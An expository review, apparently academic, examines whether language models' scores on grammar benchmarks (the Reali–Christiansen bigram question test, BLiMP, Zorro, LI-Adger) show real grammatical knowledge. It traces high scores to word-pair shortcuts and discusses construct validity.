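(Pr(H | E) − Pr(H)) × Pr(E) = (Pr(H) − Pr(H | ¬E)) × Pr(¬E)

Here Pr(H | E) is the probability of H given a pass. If a failure would lower the probability that the model has the ability, a pass must raise it, and the less likely result changes it more. On the demanding test in the table, a pass has a probability of about 0.14 and raises the probability that the model has the knowledge by 0.68. A failure has a probability of about 0.86 and lowers it by 0.11.

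This equation measures changes in probability instead of odds, so the starting point matters. If we were already 90% sure that the model had the knowledge, a pass on the demanding test would add about 0.10 and a failure would subtract about 0.11. The pass would still change the odds more, but the probability could rise by at most 0.10.

Rushing's more careful version of the heuristic has four conditions, where A means that the theoretical feature is present:

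1. Pr(H | E) = Pr(H). A pass by itself changes nothing.
2. Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | A). If the feature is present, a pass makes the ability more likely.
3. Pr(H | ¬E, ¬A) < Pr(H | ¬A). If the feature is absent, a failure makes the ability less likely.
4. Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | E). Among systems that pass, those with the feature are more likely to have the ability.

Condition 1 amounts to s = f. Rushing proves that the four conditions together imply Pr(A | ¬E) > Pr(A | E), so the feature is more likely to be present after a failure than after a pass.

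An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose that with symbol grounding, the probability of understanding is 0.9 after a pass and 0.7 after a failure, and that without grounding, it is 0.3 after a pass and 0.1 after a failure. Condition 1 requires the overall probability to be the same after either result, say 0.4. The probability of grounding must then be one sixth after a pass and one half after a failure. Rushing remarks that a trash can that failed to answer our questions would therefore become more likely to have symbol grounding.

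The proof works, but probably few critics accept condition 1. In the passage Rushing quotes, Bender and Koller ask researchers to be "extra careful" in designing tests, which doesn't imply that s equals f. A critic who is certain that understanding requires grounding, and that a model lacks it, can also ignore a pass without contradiction. That critic's view rests entirely on theory and gives understanding a probability of zero, which no test result can change.

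Rushing also considers a weaker position, which he finds in a 2023 paper by Ellie Pavlick, that behaviour is only slight evidence until researchers understand the mechanisms behind it. He argues that this leads to a dilemma. Let δ be the difference between the probability of the ability after a pass and after a failure. If δ is small, he proves that a pass can favour the theoretical feature only if the result changes that probability by less than δ when we know the feature is present, when we know it is absent, or both. He thinks this condition will rarely hold, which would bring back the absurd conclusion. If δ isn't small, a pass can be slight evidence only if it was almost certain to happen anyway, so sophisticated behaviour would have to be commonplace.

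The weaker position can survive this argument. Suppose the probability that the model has grounding is 2% after a pass and 1% after a failure. Suppose also that if it has grounding, the probability that it understands is 90% after a pass and 30% after a failure, and that if it lacks grounding, these probabilities are 0.2% and 0.1%. Overall, the probability of understanding is then about 2% after a pass and 0.4% after a failure. A pass makes grounding more likely but raises the probability of understanding by less than two percentage points. If we knew that the model had grounding, the difference would be 60 points. This is close to what the cautious critics believe, and it isn't absurd.

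*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) defends a recent form of the sceptical view. It proposes building systems that have no cognition but produce the same outputs as a supposedly cognitive model, to show that the outputs alone don't justify attributing an ability. Such a demonstration is useful because it proves that f is above zero, but it doesn't show that s equals f, or how likely the model is to work in the same way as the imitation.

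Rushing proposes considering the different ways a system could have produced the behaviour and weighing each by how plausible it is. A surprising pass should also change our view of which explanations are plausible. For a grammar test, this means listing the shortcuts that would let a model pass and judging how likely a model is to have learned one of them.

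## Question formation: a success that word pairs explain

One early model that passed a test on English yes/no questions was simple enough for researchers to check its choices by hand, so they can say exactly how it passed. They can rarely do this for other models.

In *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus* (2005), Reali and Christiansen tried to show that speech to children contains indirect evidence about which auxiliary to move. They trained a bigram model on 10,705 utterances that adults addressed to children aged 13 to 21 months. Most were short and simple, such as "Where is my apple?" None was a yes/no question with a relative clause inside its subject, the kind of question used in the test.

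The test consisted of 100 pairs of questions built from two templates:

- Acceptable: Is [noun phrase] who/that is A B?
- Unacceptable: Is [noun phrase] who/that A is B?

A and B are words or phrases that can follow "is", such as "hungry" or "in the kitchen". One pair was "Is the lady who is there eating?" and "Is the lady who there is eating?" Every word in the test occurred in the training text, but many pairs of neighbouring words did not. An unseen pair would normally have a probability of zero, which would make the probability of the whole sentence zero. Reali and Christiansen avoided this by averaging two figures, a technique called smoothing:

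P(w₂ | w₁) = ½ × C(w₁w₂) / C(w₁) + ½ × C(w₂) / N

C is the number of times a word or word pair occurs in the training text, and N is the total number of words in that text. The first half of the formula measures how often the second word follows the first. The second half measures how common the second word is overall, and it is never zero for a word that occurs in the training text.

The model's score for a sentence of n words was its cross-entropy:

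H = −(1/n) × log₂[P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₂) × … × P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁)]

The two questions in a pair have the same length, so choosing the one with the lower cross-entropy is the same as choosing the more probable one.

The model chose the acceptable question in 96 of the 100 pairs, a surprising result for a model that cannot represent a clause. Reali and Christiansen concluded that "there is sufficiently rich statistical information available in child-directed speech" to separate the two kinds of question, even without direct examples.

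### What decided the model's choices

Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment with 9,643 utterances from the same recordings and 100 pairs of their own. Their model chose correctly in 87. They then traced its choices to particular word pairs, using this example:

- Acceptable: Is the little boy who is crying hurt?
- Unacceptable: Is the little boy who crying is hurt?

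Both questions begin "Is the little boy who", so the word pairs in that stretch can't favour either one. The "is" that has moved to the front therefore plays no part in the decision. Only the last three word pairs differ. Their smoothed probabilities, multiplied by 1,000, are:

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | "who is": 127.66 + 7.18 = 134.84 | "is crying": 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 | "crying hurt": 0 + 0.03 = 0.03 |
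| Unacceptable | "who crying": 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 | "crying is": 0 + 7.18 = 7.18 | "is hurt": 0 + 0.03 = 0.03 |

Five of the six pairs never occur in the training text, so their probabilities depend only on how common the second word is. Even "is crying" is missing, because the adults said things like "she's crying" and the model treated "she's" as a single word. "Is crying" and "who crying" end in the same word, so they have the same probability and cancel out. So do "crying hurt" and "is hurt":

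P(acceptable) / P(unacceptable) = (134.84 × 0.04 × 0.03) / (0.04 × 7.18 × 0.03) = 134.84 / 7.18 ≈ 19

The acceptable question is about 19 times as probable as the other, entirely because "is" often follows "who" in the training text and never follows "crying". *Statistics vs. UG in language acquisition*, an earlier report by Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues on the same work, gives counts that add up to 47 occurrences of "who". The next word is "is" in 12 of them, and half of 12/47 is 0.12766, which appears in the table as 127.66.

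The same thing happened throughout the test because the template puts "who is" or "that is" in every acceptable question and in none of the unacceptable ones. Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the 87 successes to these two word pairs. Kam's doctoral dissertation, *Contributions of Statistical Induction to Models of Syntax Acquisition* (2009), divides these 80 into three groups. In 47 cases, no other distinguishing word pair occurred in the training text. In 15, "who is" or "that is" outweighed familiar word pairs in the unacceptable question. In the other 18, the acceptable question contained further familiar pairs, but the model would have chosen it without them. Using only the other word pairs, the model would have chosen correctly 16% of the time and incorrectly 36%, with ties in 48%.

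Word pairs also explain the model's mistakes. In Reali and Christiansen's experiment, it wrongly preferred "Is the alligator that there is red?" because "there is" was even more common than "that is".

The training text contained only 19 relative clauses introduced by "who" or "that", and none had "is" as the next word. Relative clauses with "who is" would at least have been relevant evidence, since a child might have learned from them that "is" can follow "who". Instead, all 12 instances of "who is" came from questions such as "Who is in there?", and all 23 instances of "that is" came from sentences such as "That is a rose." The model did well on relative clauses because English happens to use the same words in other kinds of sentences.

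### Questions without the cue

Kam and colleagues next removed this coincidence. In one test they marked relative pronouns as separate words, "who-rel" and "that-rel", in both the training text and the questions. In another they replaced these pronouns with "the", to imitate languages such as German, where many relative pronouns look like the word for "the".

They also tried three other kinds of question. The first had object relatives, in which the noun is the object of the verb in the relative clause:

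- Acceptable: Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?
- Unacceptable: Is the wagon your sister pushing is red?

The second used "do":

- Acceptable: Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?
- Unacceptable: Does the boy who play the drum wants a cookie?

The third test was in Dutch, where an ordinary verb can move to the front. The Dutch for "Does the baby that is sitting on the new chair want a cookie?" begins with "wil" ("wants"), and the unacceptable version begins with "zit" ("sits"). For this test they trained the model on 21,557 utterances spoken to Dutch children.

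| Test | Pairs | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original type of question | 100 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Relative pronouns marked | 100 | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| Relative pronouns replaced by "the" | 100 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Object relatives | 100 | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Questions with "do" | 100 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch | 40 | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

A pair was undecided when the two questions had exactly the same score, usually because none of the word pairs that distinguish them occurred in the training text. Because of these ties, some of the percentages understate the model's performance. On object relatives, the model chose correctly in 35 of the 50 pairs it could decide, which is better than guessing. In the first two modified tests, however, it was wrong about twice as often as it was right, and on questions with "do" it did no better than chance.

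Kam and colleagues consider whether children might also treat the two kinds of "who" as one word and benefit from it. They point out that such children should make distinctive mistakes, such as "Hug the boy this is crying", with "this" in place of "that". They knew of no evidence that children make these mistakes, or that languages without such lookalikes are harder to learn. The two kinds of "who" may also sound different in speech, a difference that a transcript leaves out.

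Reali and Christiansen's result is still correct in a narrower form. Speech to one-year-olds contains a usable cue for one type of question, and a learner needs no innate grammar to pick it up. In their earlier conference paper, Reali and Christiansen had left open whether children do pick it up. In her dissertation, Kam agrees that a model's success "offers an existence proof that the information is present in the input", even if nobody knows what the information is. In this case, the information was which words follow "who" and "that".

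The result does not show that the model learned which auxiliary to move, or that the input is rich enough to teach that rule. A person who knows the rule can also apply it to "do" and to object relatives. A bigram model certainly lacks this knowledge, yet it scored 96%. The third premise of the existence proof therefore fails for this test, because a model can score very high without the knowledge. Any stronger model that has learned how often "is" follows "who" could pass in the same way.

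Kam and colleagues also did not show that the input is too poor. They acknowledge that another statistical learner might find evidence in the same speech that a bigram model misses. They recommend that anyone who claims that a model has learned a rule from data also explain what in the data it learned from.

### More data and more context

The training text was small, and a bigram model uses very little of it. In her dissertation, Kam therefore tried larger collections of text and a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the acceptable question.

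| Model and training text | Original type | Object relatives | Questions with "do" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram, original text | 87% | 35% | 49% |
| Bigram, 25,732 utterances to one older child | 82% | 47% | 55% |
| Bigram, 110,629 utterances to children up to age eight | 79% | 63% | 70% |
| Bigram, *Wall Street Journal*, 2.2 million sentences | 65% | 77% | 71% |
| Bigram, original text plus 100 acceptable questions | 80% | 64% | 57% |
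| Trigram, original text | 80% | 36% | 48% |
| Trigram, 110,629 utterances | 71% | 54% | 70% |
| Trigram, same utterances as parts of speech | not tested | 90% | 68% |

With more text, the bigram model got worse at the original type of question. This is easier to explain if the model relied on the word pairs "who is" and "that is" than if it had been learning the rule. A larger text contains more of the other word pairs, including those in the unacceptable questions, so the two helpful pairs no longer outweigh them.

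Object relatives improved for a similarly superficial reason. The acceptable version always has "is" after the subject of the relative clause, as in "sister is", and nouns often precede "is" in any large English text. In the *Wall Street Journal* collection, 88 of the 100 acceptable questions had a familiar word pair at that point, compared with 10 of the unacceptable ones.

Adding examples of the right answer didn't teach the model the rule either. Kam wrote 50 acceptable questions with object relatives and 50 with "do", none identical to a test question, and added them to the original text. Performance on both types improved but stayed well short of mastery. The input now contained the missing evidence, so the main obstacle was the learner. A bigram model can't represent the connection between the front of the question and the gap in the main clause, which are many words apart.

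The 90% in the last row also came from a shortcut, although it looks more like real learning. For that test, Kam replaced each word with its part of speech, so "sister is pushing" and "cat is watching" both became a noun, a singular auxiliary and a verb ending in "-ing". This sequence was common in the training text. It occurred 65 times in the acceptable questions and never in the unacceptable ones, so it replaced "who is" as the shortcut. The score for questions with "do", which don't contain the sequence, stayed at 68%.

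Kam eventually got a bigram model to succeed on all three types by replacing every complete noun phrase with a single symbol. The model then treats the whole subject, including any relative clause, as one word next to the words before and after it. Putting brackets around the noun phrases instead gave very poor results. The success shows that information about phrases helps a great deal, but Kam supplied that information herself, and a child would still have to work out where the phrases are.

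### Learners with other sources of evidence

Reali and Christiansen had also tested a simple recurrent network, the type that Lewis and Elman used, and it too favoured the acceptable questions. But they trained it on parts of speech instead of words, with a single label for all pronouns. Kam argues that this made the original coincidence even more helpful. The network could learn from "She sings" that a verb often follows a pronoun, and so predict one after the "who" of a relative clause. By the same reasoning, it should rate "It did you say?" as highly as "What did you say?", since the two have the same labels. She did not test the network on such sentences, so her explanation of its success is plausible but not demonstrated.

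People learn more than the frequencies of word pairs. Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005), in *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, found that both people and a simple network could succeed on sequences whose word pairs had a frequency of zero. A bigram model's failure is therefore weak evidence about what children can learn from statistics.

In *Statistical Learning of Complex Questions*, Fitz tested a learner that tracks word pairs and also how often each word comes anywhere before each of the others in a sentence. He gave it the words of a question in jumbled order, and it had to put them in order one at a time. He used several auxiliaries and both subject and object relatives, and designed his artificial language so that sequences such as "that run" were common, which made the wrong question harder to avoid.

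After training on 20,000 sentences, none of them a question with a relative clause, the learner ordered 91% of the test questions acceptably. It never produced a question with the wrong auxiliary at the front. On object relatives it scored 71%, while bigram and trigram models produced no correct questions. The learner clearly did better than word pairs, but its training was favorable. Half of Fitz's sentences contained relative clauses, compared with about 0.4% of the utterances in Kam's original text. The learner also received exactly the words it needed, as a stand-in for an intended meaning.

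Children might also find the phrases themselves. Clark and Eyraud (2006), in *Learning Auxiliary Fronting with Grammatical Inference*, built a learner that groups sequences of words if they can replace each other. Suppose its input includes "The boy is hurt" and "The boy who is crying is hurt". It can infer that "the boy" and "the boy who is crying" are interchangeable. From "Is the boy hurt?" it can then derive "Is the boy who is crying hurt?" It has no similar basis for accepting "Is the boy who crying is hurt?", because "the boy who crying" never appears where "the boy" does.

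This route is much closer to the target knowledge because the learner treats a subject of any length as a unit and does not need any particular word pair to be common. However, as Kam notes, Clark and Eyraud did not intend their data to be a realistic sample of what children hear. Fitz and Chang (2017) look for the missing information in meaning rather than in the words. They argue that the meaning a speaker wants to express already has a structure that can guide a learner to the right question.

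## Grammar benchmarks that simple rules can pass

The bigram model succeeded on one type of question built from one pair of templates. Researchers usually test models on benchmarks that cover many rules of grammar, hoping that a shortcut for one rule will have little effect on the total score. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues examined two of these benchmarks, BLiMP and Zorro, and found shortcuts for most of their parts.

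### BLiMP, Zorro and BabyBERTa

BLiMP has 67 sentence patterns in 12 categories, with 1,000 minimal pairs for each pattern. Linguists wrote the templates, a program generated the sentences from them, and crowd workers confirmed which sentence in a pair was acceptable (*BLiMP*, 2019).

Researchers had good reasons to treat BLiMP as a test of grammar. The two sentences in a pair are almost identical, so differences in topic or length can't explain much of a model's preference. Researchers can also test a model without first training it on labelled sentences. People have taken the test as well. According to Bazin and colleagues, 20 paid evaluators each judged five pairs from every pattern.

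Many of BLiMP's words are rare in speech to children. Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021), in *BabyBERTa*, therefore built Zorro, which has 23 patterns and a vocabulary suited to models trained on such speech. They adapted most of the patterns from BLiMP, leaving out those that didn't fit the small vocabulary and those on which models had scored poorly. This selection probably made Zorro easier than BLiMP.

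Huebner and colleagues trained BabyBERTa on 5 million words of speech to American children aged one to six. BabyBERTa is a small transformer that learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. The best of three runs scored 80.5% on Zorro, compared with 81.0% for RoBERTa, a larger network trained on 30 billion words. The researchers concluded that the two networks had comparable grammatical knowledge.

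That comparison depended on how they scored the sentences. When they hid each word of a test sentence in turn and added up the errors, RoBERTa's score rose to 90.2%, while BabyBERTa's stayed at about 78%. They also reported that BabyBERTa was at chance on several kinds of grammar, including adjunct islands, and called for more research before drawing strong conclusions about what children can learn. Even so, a score near 80% after 5 million words looks like the kind of positive result an existence proof needs.

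### What 5-gram models can do

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on the same speech as BabyBERTa. One predicted words. The other predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, which reduces the problem of word sequences that never occur in a small training text. They also wrote simple rules by hand for every pattern. The average scores were:

| | BabyBERTa | 5-gram, words | 5-gram, parts of speech | Hand-written rules |
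|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro | 78.91% | 63.44% | 57.59% | 93.97% |
| BLiMP | 60.72% | 50.72% | 37.93% | 84.35% |

BabyBERTa did better on average than either 5-gram model, but at least one of the two beat it on 11 of Zorro's 23 patterns. The same happened on about a third of BLiMP's 67 patterns. The count is 21 in the article's text, 23 in its summary table and 22 in the detailed scores.

The published article also mistakenly gives the word-based 5-gram model's Zorro score as 78.91%, which is BabyBERTa's score. It contrasts this figure with the 60.5% that a 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion words of news scored on BLiMP, and infers that Zorro is a much weaker benchmark. The correct Zorro figure is 63.44%, which is close to the BLiMP score, so the contrast disappears. The hand-written rules are better evidence that Zorro is weaker, because they scored almost ten points higher on Zorro than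 on BLiMP.

A 5-gram model can beat BabyBERTa on a test that isn't easy. Both failed one BLiMP pattern about long-distance questions, where the word-based model scored 25.8% and BabyBERTa 14.9%. The patterns on which both did well are a bigger problem for the existence proof, because high scores on them don't require a learner to represent phrases or clauses. On Zorro's test of pronoun forms, such as "he" and "him", the word-based model scored 99.6% and BabyBERTa 94.7%. On questions about the object of a verb, the model that predicted parts of speech scored 100% and BabyBERTa 98.8%.

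Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also counted a pair as correct if either 5-gram model got it right. This combined score was 83.43% on Zorro, higher than BabyBERTa's. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair but took the result as a further sign that surface properties were enough to solve the patterns. It is weak evidence for that, because the score is about what we would expect if the two models made their errors independently. Both would then be wrong on about 0.37 × 0.42, or 16%, of the pairs, giving a combined score of about 84%. The same calculation for BLiMP gives 69%, close to the actual 68%.

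Some patterns did defeat the 5-gram models:

| Zorro pattern | BabyBERTa | 5-gram, words | 5-gram, parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands in phrases joined by "and" | 97.1% | 43.4% | 55.6% |
| Reflexives | 89.4% | 45.9% | 3.6% |
| "This" or "these" separated from its noun by an adjective | 89.9% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Verb separated from its subject by a phrase | 72.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On these patterns, BabyBERTa must have used something that the 5-gram models had not learned from the same speech, but it doesn't have to be grammatical structure. For instance, a network can learn that two words are used in similar ways and so handle a sequence that wasn't in its training data, while a 5-gram model can only count sequences.

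### Rules that ignore structure

The hand-written rules show how much a learner could achieve without any notion of a phrase. Each one looks only at which words a sentence contains, how they are spelled, where they stand or how long the sentence is. For example:

- For adjunct islands in Zorro, choose the sentence whose third-last word is "the".
- For superlatives in Zorro, choose the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer".
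- For three other Zorro patterns, choose the sentence that begins with "the".
- For four BLiMP patterns, choose the sentence without the word "ever".

All of these rules scored 100% because a template puts the same kinds of words in the same places every time. A thousand pairs from one template are therefore closer to one question repeated a thousand times than to a thousand different questions. The rules solved 14 of Zorro's patterns perfectly but fewer than a quarter of BLiMP's.

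Vázquez Martínez and colleagues claim only that it is hard to rule out that networks use these rules. They point out that such rules can handle much of the speech children hear. For example, almost every "himself" in that speech follows "he" or a male noun, with no other noun it could refer to.

The rules' average of 84% on BLiMP is not an estimate of what a model without grammar would score, because the researchers knew the right answers and could choose a new rule for every pattern. A language model is trained without labelled pairs and must handle all 67 patterns with the same weights. The rules prove that the pass rate without knowledge of grammar can be high, but the actual rate depends on which shortcuts training is likely to produce. A network trained to predict words has no obvious reason to prefer sentences whose third-last word is "the". It could more easily learn to make a verb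 agree with the first noun in the sentence, because in simple speech that noun is usually the subject.

BLiMP is vulnerable to that second shortcut. In four of its six subject-verb agreement patterns, the verb comes straight after its subject, so a bigram model could in principle solve them. The other two put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, but the subject is still always the first noun.

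BabyBERTa's scores suggest that it had not learned the first-noun rule, at least for BLiMP's vocabulary. It scored only 29% and 36% on the two patterns with a distracting noun, where the rule would have given the right answer. The larger networks in the original BLiMP study did far better on both patterns than the 5-gram model trained on news, which scored well below chance. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues accept that these networks had learned some long-distance pattern, but BLiMP's sentences can't show whether it was agreement with the subject or with the first noun.

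### The LI-Adger sentences

As an alternative, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger dataset, which linguists had assembled to check their own judgments against those of ordinary speakers. It contains 519 sentence types, 300 from articles published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010 and 219 from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. For each type, researchers wrote eight plausible sentences with the same structure but different words.

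It covers far more kinds of structure than the template-based benchmarks, and its sentences make sense, whereas BLiMP includes oddities such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" and Zorro has "the lie on the foot is flat". Zorro's sentences are implausible by design, according to *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023). BLiMP's creators argued that strangeness does no harm because it affects both sentences in a pair. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that it might interact with the rule under test, and cite evidence that implausible meanings can affect people's judgments even when they only have to choose between two sentences.

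People also rated the LI-Adger sentences on a scale, in addition to choosing between them. In the main task, called magnitude estimation, participants gave each sentence a number for how acceptable it was compared with a reference sentence. Researchers then converted the numbers to standard deviations above or below the average:

| Sentence | Linguists' label | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| John tried to win. | Acceptable | 1.45 |
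| John tried himself to win. | Unacceptable | −0.87 |
| Sarah counted the change accurately. | Acceptable | 1.23 |
| Sarah accurately counted the change. | Unacceptable | 1.21 |

The last two ratings are almost the same, so ordinary speakers did not share the linguists' judgment of that pair. A model that preferred the supposedly unacceptable sentence would lose a point without disagreeing much with people.

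Vázquez Martínez and colleagues arranged the sentences into 2,391 minimal pairs and tested several networks on them. For comparison, they used an earlier trigram model trained on 100 million words of British English. One of its two scores was the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which corrects a sentence's probability for its length and for rare words:

SLOR = (1/n) × the sum over all n words of [log P(word given the words before it) − log P(word)]

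The second term is the word's overall frequency. Scored this way, the trigram model did about as well as the BabyBERTa networks and came close to a RoBERTa model trained on 10 million words. All the networks were further behind people than they had been on BLiMP.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues used this result to argue against Warstadt and Bowman. They argued that if a positive result is meaningful whenever a model achieves it, then the trigram model is as suitable a model of language acquisition as BabyBERTa. That is implausible, because a trigram model cannot represent a subject or a clause. So a high score alone can't make a model informative about how people learn.

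Warstadt and Bowman could dispute part of this criticism. The trigram model was trained on twenty times as much text as BabyBERTa, more than a young child hears, and their argument covers only models without such an advantage. Both models also scored well below humans, and by a strict standard neither result was positive. Neither reply answers the main objection, which is that a model that certainly lacks the target knowledge can score as well as the network, so the network's score is no evidence that it has that knowledge. LI-Adger has the same problem when researchers use it to produce a single overall score. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues concede that its results can be ambiguous and recommend using it alongside other tests.

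Their second experiment used the eight versions of each sentence type. If people judge mainly by structure, they should rate the eight about equally. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues put all the judgments on the same scale and measured how far they varied within a type:

| | Average spread within a sentence type (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| People | 0.288 |
| Trigram model, probability | 0.331 |
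| BabyBERTa trained on Wikipedia | 0.451 |
| RoBERTa trained on 10 million words | 0.518 |
| BERT-large | 0.554 |
| Trigram model, SLOR | 0.599 |

The networks' judgments depended on the choice of words much more than people's did. The networks' average judgments correlated strongly with one another but much less with people's. BabyBERTa's average judgments correlated very strongly with the trigram model's probabilities.

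These differences are a poor measure of grammar, even though they make the networks look unlike people. The system closest to people was the trigram model, which has almost no grammar, and a program that gave every sentence the same score would have no spread. A network that represented the structure perfectly would still give the eight sentences different probabilities, because some describe more likely events or use more common words.

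### What a minimal pair measures

Hu and colleagues make the influence of meaning precise. In their theory, a speaker first has a message and then expresses it, usually grammatically but occasionally with an error. For a well-matched minimal pair, this gives approximately:

log P(acceptable sentence) = log P(m)

log P(unacceptable sentence) = log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here m is the message and ε is the small probability that a speaker makes an error. The quantity A depends on how many errors are possible and how common similar messages are, but the theory treats it as constant. When we subtract one line from the other, the probability of the message cancels out and only the penalty for the error remains.

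The cancellation fails if the two sentences express different messages. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". A model that has learned the grammatical rule could still assign the second sentence a higher probability, because people refer to someone as "he" far more often than they mention anyone called Cordelia.

On these grounds, Hu and colleagues criticize Vázquez Martínez and colleagues for using pairs that are not tightly controlled, which could make models look worse than they are. One pair that Hu and colleagues examined from *Linguistic Inquiry* paired a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence." But their set combined two collections, only one of which is part of LI-Adger, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues describe their own pairs as matched for words. Poor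 matching might explain some of the gap between networks and people, but it would not explain why a trigram model did as well as BabyBERTa on the same pairs.

Other critics reject the comparison of paired sentences. In 2024 Evelina Leivada and colleagues argued that people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without seeing a second version of it. In a passage that Hu and colleagues quote, they wrote that a model's need for the pair is already "an inherent discrepancy from humans". They think that if probability reveals grammar, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

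No probability threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, as Chomsky predicted in 1957. Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from five English collections, scored them with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, and tried several corrections for length and word frequency. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On standard minimal pairs, the same models chose correctly about 80% of the time. Hu and colleagues argue that the scores should overlap even for a model that knows the grammar, because an unlikely message can make a grammatical sentence less probable than an ungrammatical one.

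Leivada and colleagues are right that people can do something a raw probability can't. This matters if the model is meant to copy a human speaker, but it matters less for an existence proof, which needs only some way to find out whether the model has the knowledge. The objection is also weaker against BLiMP's human scores, because the people who took that test also chose between two sentences.

But the theory doesn't answer Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' main objection. It shows that a well-matched pair removes the effect of the message, so a model's preference must have another source. In a 5-gram model, that source is a familiar run of words. Hu and colleagues assume that the model has learned a reasonably accurate distribution over sentences, but the test was partly meant to find out whether a model trained on a child's amount of language has done so.

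### Scores since BabyBERTa

Later networks do better on BLiMP than BabyBERTa did. GPT-BERT, a 2024 transformer that combines two ways of predicting words, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, according to Bazin and colleagues. A model with the GPT-2 design scored 75% after 100 million words.

*A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM* (Păpușoi and Nisioi, 2025) compares a slightly altered GPT-BERT with simpler models trained on the same 10 million words. GPT-BERT scored 80%, while the n-gram models scored at most 63% and the LSTMs at most 66%. Short word sequences explain much less of GPT-BERT's score than of BabyBERTa's, so the 5-gram objection is weaker for GPT-BERT.

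Păpușoi and Nisioi also found that the BabyLM Challenge's scoring program counted ties as correct answers. In 22 of BLiMP's 67 patterns, the two sentences contain the same words in a different order, so any method that ignores word order ties on every pair. A method that just added up word frequencies scored 66% overall, but 50% without those patterns. A dummy model that gave both sentences the same probability scored 100%. The 2025 version of the program still had the flaw. It probably made little difference to the scores of real networks, since these are sensitive to word order and should rarely give two different sentences exactly the same probability.

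The fall to 50% is one point in BLiMP's favor, because it means a learner can't pass the remaining patterns just by preferring common words. But beating simple statistical models doesn't show that a network has learned structure. On one pattern that tests whether words such as "these" agree with the noun, GPT-BERT scored 98.6% and an n-gram model 49.2%. The network had evidently learned which nouns are singular and which are plural, which the n-gram model could not learn from so little text. But Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' rule scores 96.8% on the same pattern, mostly by checking whether the noun ends in "-s".

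## Ways to check that a test measures the knowledge

Psychologists who test people also have to work out what a high score means. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to establish it.

### Construct validity in psychology

A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or reasoning ability, that nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagined a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense each student is, and hardly at all with the students' career aims, anxiety is the better interpretation. Cronbach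 and Meehl called the relations that a theory predicts for a construct its nomological network. The better the scores fit this network, the more reason there is to accept the interpretation.

Samuel Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two ways a test can go wrong. The test can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant. An irrelevant factor can make the test too hard, as when a history exam demands advanced reading skills, or too easy, as when a student already knows the passage in a reading test. Messick's "construct-irrelevant easiness" is what linguists and AI researchers call a shortcut. BLiMP's simplest agreement items have both faults. They leave out verbs that are far from their subjects, and a learner can pass them by knowing which words tend to appear next to each other.

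Cronbach and Meehl's network is one of three influential accounts of how to establish validity. Messick treated validity as a property of the interpretation of a score, and Michael Kane later turned this idea into a method. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarizes Kane's method as a chain of inferences, each needing its own support. In a grammar test, the chain runs from a model's choices to a score, from the score to other sentences of the same kind, and from there to command of the rule in general. Denny Borsboom's stricter account requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

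### Applying the theory to AI models

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should apply Cronbach and Meehl's account of construct validity to language models. He finds Borsboom's account too demanding because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess an internal attribute called reasoning. He objects to Kane's approach because it offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. He proposes that researchers start with an established theory of human abilities, build tests for the narrow tasks it describes, and check whether models' scores correlate as the theory predicts.

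Yet Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adopt the argument-based account. They write the inference as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of further assumptions, and I is the conclusion. Researchers should state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each one, and weaken the conclusion if the evidence falls short.

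Freiesleben is the first author of both papers, which disagree less than they seem to because they address different kinds of test. The argument-based paper mainly concerns predictive benchmarks, such as sorting images into categories, where the task is fairly clear. The later paper concerns broad abilities whose meaning is disputed. Freiesleben also accepts that the two accounts can complement each other.

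The argument-based account fits the existence proof more naturally. The proof's conclusion is already explicit, and its third premise, that passing requires the target knowledge, is one of the assumptions in A. A rule such as English question formation is also much better defined than reasoning. The network account still provides a useful check, because a learner that knows the rule should do well on questions with "is", on questions with "do" and on object relatives. Kam and colleagues' bigram model scored 87% on the first type but failed to master the other two, and a mismatch like this should make researchers doubt a test.

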